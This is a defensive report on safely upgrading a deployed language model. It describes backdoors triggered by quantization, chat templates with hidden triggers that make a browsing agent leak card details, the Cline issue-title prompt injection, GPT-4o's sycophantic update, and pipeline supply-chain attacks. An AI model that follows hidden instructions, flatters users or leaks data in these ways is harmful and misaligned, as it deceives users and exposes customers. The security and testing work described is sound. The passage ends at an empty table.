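An attacker may not need to alter the main model. Many companies add a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained malicious adapters that take effect when the genuine main model is compressed. They trained one, for content moderation, to work with five compression methods. It also worked with settings they had kept out of training, though its success rate varied from 25% to 94%.

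| Attack | Behaviour measured | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b mentions a fast-food brand in its answer | 0.1% | up to 74.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B writes code without the tested vulnerabilities | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B gives in to a jailbreak, an attempt to make it answer a harmful request | 8.0% | 93.7% |
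| Liu and Yan | Qwen3.5-9B calls the attacker's tool after the trigger phrase | 0% | up to 87% |
| Li and colleagues | The moderation adapter approves requests on a prohibited topic | 7.3% | 47.7% to 94.0% |

These are laboratory results, and Liu and Yan don't claim that any public model contains such a backdoor.

Adding random noise to the weights before compression can break the attack by moving many weights out of the ranges it depends on. On the model Phi-2, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code after compression from 18.5% to 97.5%. Ten times as much noise cut the share of programming problems the compressed model solved from 43.6% to 13.8%. The right amount differs between models, and a company that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor can't measure how much noise removes it. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair that avoids this problem by using only the changes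 that compression causes inside the model on harmless inputs.

Companies often download a model that a third party has already compressed. The developer's signature doesn't cover that file, and an outsider can rarely check how the third party made it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software build for someone else to reproduce the file exactly. The support company should therefore compress its own checked copy of version 2 and sign the result. This removes the risk of a dishonest third party, but it doesn't prevent the attacks above, in which compression activates a backdoor in the original weights even when it is done honestly.

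### Instructions hidden in the chat template

An attacker can also hide behaviour in the chat template, which is a short program. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eighteen models from seven families by adding fewer than ten lines to a template. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, such as "please answer precisely", the altered template inserts the attacker's instruction before the company's system prompt. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original.

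A hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers reduced the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present, and hardly changed it when the phrase was absent. The models followed another hidden instruction, to include the attacker's web address, in about 90% of triggered answers and in none of the others. The attack worked on four inference servers because each runs the template before the model.

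The researchers also put an altered template into a model that controls a web browser. The template was triggered by the labels "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on any checkout page, so the attacker didn't have to send the victim anything. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. A template written to attack the support assistant could use "refund" or "order number" as its trigger.

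Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag the altered models. An input guardrail at the company's gateway wouldn't help either, because the template adds the instruction after the guardrail has checked the customer's message. An output guardrail might catch an unfamiliar web address, but probably not a wrong answer about the returns policy.

Reading the template is more reliable than testing it. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the developer's official template, automatically in the CI/CD pipeline. They warn that doing this across a whole hosting site would raise too many false alarms, because organisations often customise their templates for good reasons. False alarms are less of a problem for a company with one model, which can explain every difference once and store the approved text. Someone still has to read the official template, because the developer's own copy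 could be malicious. Any encoded text, or any condition that searches the customer's message for particular words, needs an explanation.

### Testing the form that customers will use

The company has to test version 2 as it will run in production, with the compressed weights, the production template, any adapter, the same server release and settings, the system prompt and the guardrails. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests on translation models. The attacked models never confused friend and enemy in synthetic military messages before compression, but did so in up to 85% of cases afterwards.

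The uncompressed model is still useful for comparison. Li and colleagues propose running the same prompts through both forms, sorted into groups by the correct decision. For each group, the company calculates

H = prompts answered acceptably before compression and unacceptably after it ÷ all prompts in the group

and rejects the model if H exceeds a limit for any group. Improvements don't cancel new errors. Suppose that compression corrects four answers out of 100 about refunds and spoils four others. Accuracy hasn't changed, but H is 4%. The company has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the compression settings.

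How much testing reveals depends on the backdoor. The attacked Gemma model mentioned the fast-food brand in three-quarters of its compressed answers, so three ordinary questions would expose it about 98% of the time. Testing would miss the moderation adapter unless the prompts included its prohibited topic. It would probably miss Liu and Yan's models too, because the testers would have to guess something close to the trigger phrase.

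### When the new version is worse without an attacker

Compression can also make a model that no one has tampered with less accurate. Li and colleagues tested an unmodified published adapter that labels the sentiment of financial text. It scored 95.6 out of 100 uncompressed and about the same with three 4-bit methods, but only 79 with two others. A company that changed its compression method during an upgrade could lose that much accuracy and wrongly blame the new model.

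Resistance to attack also varies between models that haven't been tampered with. In the 2025 tests by Egashira and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded 20.0% of the time against the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B and 6.0% against Qwen2.5-3B. These are different models, not successive versions of one, so the figures show how much replacing a model can change resistance to jailbreaks, but not how often an upgrade weakens it.

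Improving a model's ability might make it less secure. Fogel and colleagues found that models that followed instructions more faithfully also followed hidden instructions more often, though they didn't establish that one causes the other. Their attempts to hijack agents with altered templates succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often ran out of room while reasoning, before it could act on the hidden instruction. A later version that fixed this weakness could be easier to hijack.

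Prompts and guardrails written for version 1 may stop working too. A guardrail that detects when version 1 reveals an order by recognising its usual wording might miss the same information when version 2 words it differently. Keeping the old chat template is also risky. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research, called ChatBug, in which models complied with requests they would normally refuse because the template didn't match the one used in their training.

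A defence can also score well because it stops the model from working. In one of Fogel and colleagues' tests, a warning in the prompt reduced the success rate of hijacks against a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks. Security tests therefore need to include ordinary customer questions as well as hostile ones.

Testing each defence separately isn't enough. *Landseer* (Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 machine-learning defences in about 700 combinations and found that some interfered with each other, depending on the stage and order in which they were applied. The study covered techniques such as cleaning training data and watermarking models, so it is limited evidence about chatbot guardrails, but it is still a reason to test the whole combination of defences the company intends to run.

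### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company makes 300 prompt-injection attempts against version 2 and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For other test sizes with no successful attempts, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would still pass the 300-attempt test 22% of the time.

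Comparing two versions takes more trials. Suppose that attacks succeed against version 1 in 2% of trials and against version 2 in 4%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The number of trials needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

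where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection. With only 300 trials per version, the company would notice that the rate had doubled about 30% of the time.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only prompts on which the versions' results differ affect the comparison. In the best case, where version 2 fails on every prompt that defeated version 1 and on another 2%, about 400 prompts are enough.

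The calculations assume independent trials, and the company may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of ten attacks than from the ten attacks alone. Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The company should therefore decide before testing which results will block the release.

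These percentages describe only prompts like the ones in the test, so they don't apply to an attacker who adapts. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse whatever worked. A hidden trigger is even harder to detect by testing. The altered templates sent the model the same text as the clean ones unless the trigger phrase was present, so more trials without the phrase would not have revealed the trigger.

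To test the new model against adaptive attackers, the company has to let people attack the complete system for a fixed time. The testers should know how the guardrails work and revise their attempts after each answer. The test shows what a given amount of effort achieved, for example that two skilled people failed in two days, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

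OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

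Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the evaluation and user-trial results against the testers' impressions, and it decided to release the update.

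By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

A larger trial with the same measurements might only have made OpenAI more confident, because user approval partly measured the sycophancy itself. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised changes to training and system prompts.

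The support company's gateway also sends some requests to a hosted model. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the April update in advance and that its release notes had too little information. The support company should therefore rerun its main tests against the hosted model on a schedule instead of waiting for an announcement.

### A release gate for version 2

The support company can turn all this into a release gate, a set of tests that version 2 must pass before it receives any customer traffic, even in a canary release. The tests run on the production combination, with a copy of the order database that contains invented customers. The limits below are reasonable choices for this example, not an industry standard.

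| Test | Version 2 fails if | Who may waive a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chat template and configuration | Anyone finds a difference from the developer's originals, or a condition on customers' wording, that nobody can explain | Nobody |
| Run 300 ordinary prompts on each main topic, compressed and uncompressed | H exceeds 2% for any topic | The manager of the support service |
| Run the same prompts and watch the tools | Version 2 makes a tool call that the task didn't need and nobody can explain | Nobody |
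| Make the same 1,140 injection and jailbreak attempts against both versions | The data don't rule out an increase of 2 percentage points or more, at 95% confidence | The head of security |
| Make 300 attempts to obtain another customer's order | Any attempt succeeds | Nobody |
| Let two skilled people attack the system for two days | They obtain another customer's data or an unauthorised refund | Nobody |
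| Have support staff hold 100 conversations with version 2 | Any of them objects to its behaviour | The manager of the support service |

In the comparison of 1,140 attempts, the company must show that version 2 doesn't fail much more often than version 1 before releasing it. If the company instead blocked the release only after finding a statistically significant increase in failures, running a smaller test would make approval more likely, because small tests rarely detect an increase. If both versions fail in 2% of trials, 1,140 attempts on each are normally enough to rule out an increase of more than about 1.1 percentage points. If both fail much more often than 2% of the time, the company needs more attempts.

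The company should also test version 1 against the attempts to obtain another customer's order. If they succeed against both versions, delaying the upgrade won't protect customers from them, and the company has to restrict the order lookup itself.

The company sets the limits before it sees any results. Neither the engineer who prepared the upgrade nor the AI agent that proposes releases can waive a failure. The agent and the CI/CD pipeline have no permission to edit the test prompts or limits. A waiver has to state the reason and an expiry date. A waiver might be justified if version 2 answers slightly worse but the upgrade removes a serious vulnerability from the server.

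When a model passes the tests, the record should list the server version and settings, and the digests of the compressed weights, template and adapter. If an engineer later switches to a different 4-bit quantization method, the company has to run the tests again.

Even then, version 2 could contain a backdoor whose trigger no tester used. The company can limit the damage by making the order database check who is logged in and return only that customer's orders, whatever the model requests.

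## Protecting the build pipeline and its secrets

Once version 2 is ready, the support company's CI/CD pipeline packages and signs it, then writes it to the model registry. An attacker who can run code in the pipeline could swap in another model and sign it in the company's name. In the best-documented attacks of 2026, though, the attackers wanted the credentials that pipelines hold, which they could use to publish malicious software or enter cloud accounts.

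### How a job gets its code and credentials

Most of these attacks involved GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. It runs workflows, which are files of instructions stored in the code repository. A workflow lists one or more jobs and the events that start them, called triggers, such as a new commit or a newly opened issue. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub normally provides a new virtual machine for every job, but a company can register its own machines as self-hosted runners. The support company might do this to test version 2 on graphics processors it already owns.

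A job that packages version 2 might run like this:

1. The runner copies the company's code from the repository.
2. It downloads the third-party steps that the workflow names. GitHub calls these actions, and each is a program from somebody else's repository, such as a vulnerability scanner.
3. GitHub sends the runner the stored secrets that the job refers to, and a temporary token for the repository itself.
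4. The steps run one after another, and some install more packages from public sites.

The steps in a job share a machine and usually a user account, so one step can read files that another leaves behind or change a program that a later step runs. Giving a secret to only one step doesn't protect it from the others. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Hijacks actions-cool Tags* describes malicious code that read the memory of Runner.Worker, the GitHub program that runs a job and holds its secrets. So a compromised action meant only to tidy up old issues could steal a signing key if both are in the same job.

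Two common GitHub protections can still leave secrets exposed. Setting a workflow's permissions to none restricts only the temporary repository token and leaves the stored secrets readable, as McCarthy and Ramati (2026) point out in *Gheist*. GitHub also hides secrets in a job's log, but only where the exact text appears, so attackers encode the secrets before printing them.

### Pull requests from outsiders

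Anybody can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. The maintainers usually want to test the change, which means running a stranger's code. With GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger, a job testing a change from an outsider's copy of the repository gets no stored secrets and can't write to the project. The `pull_request_target` trigger gives the job access to secrets and permission to write, because GitHub intended it for chores such as labelling. If a workflow with this trigger also runs a script from the pull request, that script can steal the secrets.

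At the end of February 2026, an automated attacker calling itself hackerbot-claw used this route against Trivy, a popular open-source vulnerability scanner, and obtained a token with write access.

Projects should test outsiders' changes only with the ordinary trigger and never let a privileged workflow run a file from the pull request. Advice published in March by Openwall (2026) also recommends checking the author's relationship to the project and using tools that detect unsafe workflows. The author check fails if an attacker has stolen a trusted contributor's account. The support company's repository is private, so strangers can't open pull requests there, but it depends on many public projects where they can.

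### An AI agent that reads strangers' messages

The coding assistant Cline used Anthropic's Claude in a workflow that sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow copied its title into Claude's instructions. Claude could also run commands on the runner. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan explained how a stranger could get from an issue title to Cline's published software:

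1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package containing the attacker's code.
2. The code runs in the sorting job. This job has no publishing credentials, but it shares a cache with the job that builds releases. Pipelines use caches to avoid downloading the same packages every time.
3. GitHub deletes old entries when a cache is full. The attacker's code fills the cache with junk, then saves altered packages under the names that the release job will look for.
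4. The release job restores the altered packages and runs them, with the publishing tokens within reach.

Cline removed the workflow after Khan published the method on 9 February. It also tried to revoke its credentials, but one publishing token still worked. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline replaced it.

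Keeping the publishing tokens out of the agent's job was sensible, but the shared cache defeated that protection. A release job should build from pinned packages and restore nothing from a cache that less trusted jobs can write to, even though this makes the build slower.

A model that better resists prompt injection would help, but the agent's permissions matter more because an attacker can keep opening issues until one works. An agent that sorts issues needs to read text and choose labels from a fixed list, but it doesn't need to run commands. A separate program can apply the labels. The support company's own agent may read release notes and propose an upgrade, but it shouldn't be able to edit workflows or start the publishing job.

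### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the February intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at once. Aqua later acknowledged that an attacker with a still-valid token could have read the new ones.

The next attack came from TeamPCP, a criminal group that, according to the identity-management company Okta, looks for known weaknesses in projects' GitHub configurations. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* recounts that on 19 March the group used an automated Aqua account to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. The group also moved almost all the version tags of trivy-action, the pipeline step that runs Trivy, to malicious code. Unchanged workflows that requested an old, trusted version by its tag then received that code.

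CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* found that this code stole credentials and then ran the real scanner, so the job appeared to finish normally. Boost Security counts 75 moved tags out of 76, while CrowdStrike and Aqua's own advisory give 76 out of 77. Security tools track the compromise as CVE-2026-33634.

About four days later, the security company Sysdig saw an identical credential stealer in two pipeline workflows maintained by Checkmarx. Sysdig said the attackers had probably used credentials stolen through Trivy (The Hacker News, 2026).

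LiteLLM, which makes gateway software, was the next victim. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, identifies three weaknesses in its pipeline. All the steps shared one environment, which contained permanent publishing credentials, and the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning it. Boost Security found more than 230 secrets in the job that ran Trivy, including the password for publishing packages, cloud keys and the addresses of production databases.

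Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and stole the publishing credentials. Boost Security checked the scan job's logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version, 0.69.3, in every run it sampled. LiteLLM also didn't use trivy-action on GitHub. The malicious program may have run in another job or on a developer's computer. Trivy remains the most likely source, but the exact route is unconfirmed.

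On 24 March the attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public site for Python packages, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline and leaving its source code unchanged. Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so any Python program started in the same environment would run the malware, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, which someone reading network logs could easily mistake for one of LiteLLM's own addresses.

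Reports of how long the packages were available range from about 40 minutes to about three hours. LiteLLM says the first appeared at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Boost Security dates the first public warning on GitHub to 11:48, which would be after the quarantine. LiteLLM's figure is the most direct evidence, but LiteLLM also tells users to check anything they installed before 16:00, by which time it and PyPI had deleted the packages. A company should check installs from the whole period, because its own package mirror could have kept copies after PyPI withdrew them.

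The duration mattered most to pipelines that installed the newest version each time they ran. A pipeline that ran once a day at a random time had about a 3% chance of running during a 40-minute window, or 12.5% during a three-hour one. One that ran every 72 minutes had a 56% chance of running during the shorter window and was certain to run during the longer one. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its build pinned its dependencies. Some reports give a figure of 2,100 organisations, which is an estimate of how many were exposed, not how many lost credentials.

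The attacker also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account and used it at 12:49 UTC to close the public warning. Hundreds of comments from other hijacked accounts, such as "Thanks, that helped!", buried the discussion. A user who relied on the project's page for security news could have concluded that the problem was resolved. About ten minutes after closing the warning, the attacker made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes.

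### The way around commit pinning

Pinning an action to a commit hash protects a workflow if somebody moves the action's tag. In March 2025, attackers moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, which was used in more than 23,000 repositories, and teams that had pinned it to a commit were not affected. However, The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) warns that a commit hash doesn't identify the author. The article promotes a webinar by Chainguard, which offers its own catalogue of vetted actions, but Boost Security's findings support the warning.

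The weakness comes from how GitHub handles forks, which are copies of repositories. Anyone can fork a public repository and add commits to the fork. GitHub lets a repository and its forks share commits, so it delivers a commit from a stranger's fork even when a workflow requests it under the original project's name. A reference can therefore contain a trusted project's name and a full commit hash and still lead to an attacker's code.

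TeamPCP used this trick to build the malicious Trivy release. It edited a workflow and described the change as a security fix. The workflow appeared to use `actions/checkout`, GitHub's official tool for copying code onto a runner, but the hash pointed to a malicious commit. During the build, the fake checkout tool added the malware's source files, which never appeared in Trivy's repository. Homebrew, a service that compiles Trivy from the source code, therefore produced a clean build of the same version.

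This attack can't alter an existing pin unless somebody accepts the new hash or the attacker has write access, as TeamPCP did. Whenever a hash changes, a reviewer should check that the commit belongs to a branch of the original project.

GitHub's workflow lockfiles, which became generally available on 28 October 2026, automate this check. They record the commit of every action, including actions that other actions call, and require each commit to exist on a branch of the source repository. GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, doesn't yet support them. Lockfiles don't check whether the code is safe, and an attacker who controls the original project can put a malicious commit on a real branch. Some actions also build a container when they run, and that container may download unpinned packages.

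Python and JavaScript packages need their own lockfiles, which list the exact version and digest of every dependency. The pipeline should use an install command that stops if a package doesn't match the lockfile. Other install commands may update the lockfile without warning and install something new.

### Stolen accounts and the campaigns of late 2026

An attacker with a developer's token can edit a workflow. Attackers did this to tens of thousands of repositories in at least three campaigns in the autumn of 2026.

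| Campaign | Active in 2026 | Reported scale | How the secrets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction | From 31 August, with a peak on 8 and 9 October | About 1,900 accounts and more than 30,000 repositories in October | To a fixed server address |
| Gheist | From 15 September | More than 850 accounts and 13,500 branches | Through the job's own log on GitHub |
| wfx-loot | From 10 November | 4,837 accounts; the malware ran in at least 1,806 repositories | To several servers, then to a Telegram chat |

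These attacks seem to be separate campaigns, though the news coverage can make them look like one. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, described October's GhostAction wave on 9 November, the day before wfx-loot began. Aikido, which named wfx-loot, thinks it and GhostAction were probably the work of different people, according to Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*. McCarthy and Ramati, of the security company Wiz, distinguish Gheist from GhostAction by its workflow files and by how it removes the secrets. Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, treats a further campaign, Testmetest, as separate from Gheist.

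Many of the victims were the same, however. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put malware into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind. The victims likely overlap because several groups hold the same stolen tokens. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's tokens to malware on developers' computers and to earlier compromises, including Trivy's.

The GhostAction attacks began in September 2025. One early victim was FastUUID, a package that LiteLLM depends on, though GitGuardian found that no malicious release followed. According to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), the attacker reads a project's existing workflows to learn the names of its secrets, then adds a workflow called "Security Audit" that collects them. The 2026 version of the attack also searches the repository's whole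 history for keys, including keys for AI services. The owner of an exposed key therefore has to revoke it, because deleting it from the latest version of a file leaves it in the history.

The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub began blocking the malicious workflow on 9 October, and that waves on 10 and 12 October obtained nothing. Some victims had been hit in earlier waves too, which suggests they hadn't replaced their credentials.

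Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. The hold stopped every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked. GitHub doesn't apply it to private repositories, where the same attack succeeded, so the support company can't rely on it. It also misses some runs in public repositories, since wfx-loot ran in at least 1,806 of them.

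The wfx-loot attacker usually hid the malware in a workflow the project already had. The security company SafeDep found this in 7,309 of the 8,093 repositories that received malicious commits, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). After the job ran, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the log, often within a minute. A missing number in the list of workflow runs may be the only obvious trace.

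Blocking the attacker's servers soon stopped working. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found that new copies of the malware had switched to Telegram by the morning of 12 November. Gheist never needed its own server, because the attacker downloaded the secrets from GitHub, which a pipeline must be able to reach.

Developers' computers also need protection, because the tokens on them can give attackers access to the pipeline. Sophos (2026) describes how TeamPCP used a malicious code editor extension to compromise one GitHub employee's machine in May, then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

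### Replacing credentials after a theft

Aqua and Cline both replaced credentials and still suffered a second attack. If the support company creates a new registry key while the intruder can still read the pipeline's secrets, the intruder gets the new key too. The company should therefore stop the pipeline, revoke every old credential the intruder could have used, and only then create new ones. This stops releases for a while, which is why teams are tempted to replace credentials one at a time.

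Developers also have credentials other than their passwords and personal tokens. StepSecurity traced 173 of the pull requests in the November campaign to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from the hosting company Fly.io, though it found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. SafeDep advises revoking the affected person's app permissions, SSH keys and open sessions as well as their tokens.

Replacing the keys may still leave the intruder with access to the company's cloud accounts. The wfx-loot malware tried to change the rules of an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it. In Azure, it added a rule that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a stored secret. New keys don't undo either change, so someone has to compare the cloud account's access rules with an approved copy.

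### Giving each job only what it needs

LiteLLM responded to the March attack by separating its tests, security scans and publishing. The support company could divide its pipeline in a similar way:

| Job | Outside software it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Compress and package version 2 | Pinned build tools | Read access to the stored model |
| Scan the package | A pinned scanner | The package, with no credentials |
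| Test the package | The model and its server | A database of invented customers |
| Sign and publish | None beyond the runner's basic tools | Permission to sign, and to write this one model to the registry |

An attacker who compromised the scanner in this pipeline would find no publishing credentials. The last job should publish only the package whose digest matches the one that passed the tests, so that nobody can substitute another package between jobs. An attacker who compromises the packaging tools could still alter the package before testing, and the tests might miss the change.

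The publishing job doesn't need a permanent key. When it starts, it requests an identity token from GitHub, a signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow the job belongs to. The registry's cloud provider checks GitHub's signature and compares those details with a rule the company has set. If they match, the provider issues a credential that soon expires. PyPI offers the same arrangement, called Trusted Publishing, and LiteLLM began moving to it after the March attack.

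The protection depends on which workflows the rule accepts. In some organisations that Gheist attacked, Amazon's logs show workflows on the attacker's branches obtaining cloud access in this way. A rule that accepts any branch of the right repository is too broad, because anyone with write access can create a branch. The support company's rule should name the main branch and the publishing workflow, and the company should alert on requests from any other branch. Short-lived credentials also don't help if malicious code reaches the publishing job, or if the pipeline builds the malicious release, as Trivy's did in March.

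GitHub can also attach secrets to an "environment", such as production. Gheist listed a repository's environments and requested each one's secrets. To prevent this, the company has to restrict each environment to the main branch and require a person's approval. An automated check is weaker protection because the wfx-loot malware could forge passing results.

A separate job is isolated only if it runs on a separate machine. GitHub's own runners start afresh for each job, but files and credentials can remain on a self-hosted runner between jobs. In October the Gheist attacker added a job for self-hosted runners that searched the disk and every running program for secrets. The job then tried to use Docker, the software that runs containers, to reach files outside the job. The code had bugs, but a later version could fix them. The support company should rebuild its testing machine after each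 job, give it no cloud permissions and keep Docker's controls out of the job's reach. Reloading a large model each time will slow testing.

### How long to wait before installing a new version

Teams that pin their dependencies must still decide when to accept updates. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add a waiting period before adopting new package versions. Package managers such as pnpm and uv can already block recent releases. Even a one-day wait would have kept both malicious LiteLLM versions out of a pipeline.

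A waiting period relies on someone else finding the malware first. If everybody waited a week, fewer victims would be there to notice it, though security companies would still examine new packages during that time. Malware that stays inactive for a month would outlast a one-week wait. A waiting period also doesn't protect against moved tags. TeamPCP moved tags that belonged to old versions of trivy-action, which would have passed any test of age, so the company also needs commit pins.

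Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a vulnerability, because attackers who read the announcement of the fix may learn how to exploit the old version. The support company can sometimes avoid the dangerous function until it upgrades. For example, if a flaw in the transformers library lets a malicious model run code, the company can put off loading new models for a week. But it can't easily stop using a gateway that receives customers' messages all day.

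Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, applies its waiting period to routine updates but not to security fixes. This default is reasonable as long as the tool only proposes the change. But exempting anything labelled a security fix would be dangerous, because TeamPCP gave its malicious commit that label.

The support company can reasonably wait seven days before installing routine updates, and longer for build tools that never handle customers' data. It should install a fix for the gateway or the inference server within a day if attackers could reach the flaw. Before the fix is installed, one engineer confirms that the vulnerability appears in a public database as well as on the project's own page, and a second compares the new source code with the old. The pipeline then installs the update in a job without secrets and monitors it for unexpected network connections. The engineers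 should also compare the package's contents with the source, or build the package from source themselves, because the malware in the malicious Trivy and LiteLLM releases was only in the published files, and comparing source code wouldn't have exposed it.

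## Deciding who can approve and publish a release

An authorised person can publish anything through a release pipeline, even one whose secrets are well protected. The support company therefore has to decide who may start the release of version 2, who may approve it and who may change those rules. The usual principle is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. A bribed engineer, or an intruder on one engineer's laptop, then needs a second person's help.

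But software checks accounts, so an intruder with two stolen accounts counts as two people. An attacker exploited this at LiteLLM on 21 October 2026, seven months after the March compromise, and used the company's own pipeline to publish a malicious version (1.107.0) of its gateway software.

### From a leaked key to a signed release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that appeared in a public LiteLLM repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system for AI agents that propose code changes on GitHub. LiteLLM soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't reliably delete it, because GitHub may still show it to anyone who has its hash, and the report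 itself links to the old file.

The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given it one from the GitHub organisation owner's account, with all of the owner's powers. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied this token. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when they use a token from its command-line tool. GitHub issues these tokens after a two-factor login.

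*Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker began adding workflows to temporary branches of two LiteLLM repositories at 22:11 UTC that day. The workflows sent the pipeline's secrets to an outside address, including the tokens of two engineers who could maintain the company's repositories. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes. Zanki still found evidence of the runs, but only after the malicious release (*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

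On 21 October the attacker used all three tokens:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the repository that publishes LiteLLM's releases, so that the release job would fetch its source code from somewhere else. Only a few people could approve changes there, and the attacker couldn't get approval.
2. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, the attacker used the owner's token to disable the repository's restrictions and push the change. The job would now fetch code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the genuine `BerriAI/litellm`.
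3. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.
4. The job published the Python package at 11:39 and the container images at 11:46. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the records of the run.

LiteLLM normally requires each release to be approved from a special account that works only on a physical device in its office. Earlier in the week of the release, it had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish more often for a while and add fixes to older versions.

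Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid making suspicious entries in the audit log. So the relaxed rule probably only made the attack harder to notice. Even that may have helped little, since the attacker had already disabled the repository's restrictions and nobody had stopped the release.

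LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal server, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary from 23 October. Replacing only that token would have left the owner's token active. LiteLLM instead treated every credential as stolen. It removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began revoking all its tokens.

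### How long the malicious version was available

| Source | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Duration | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
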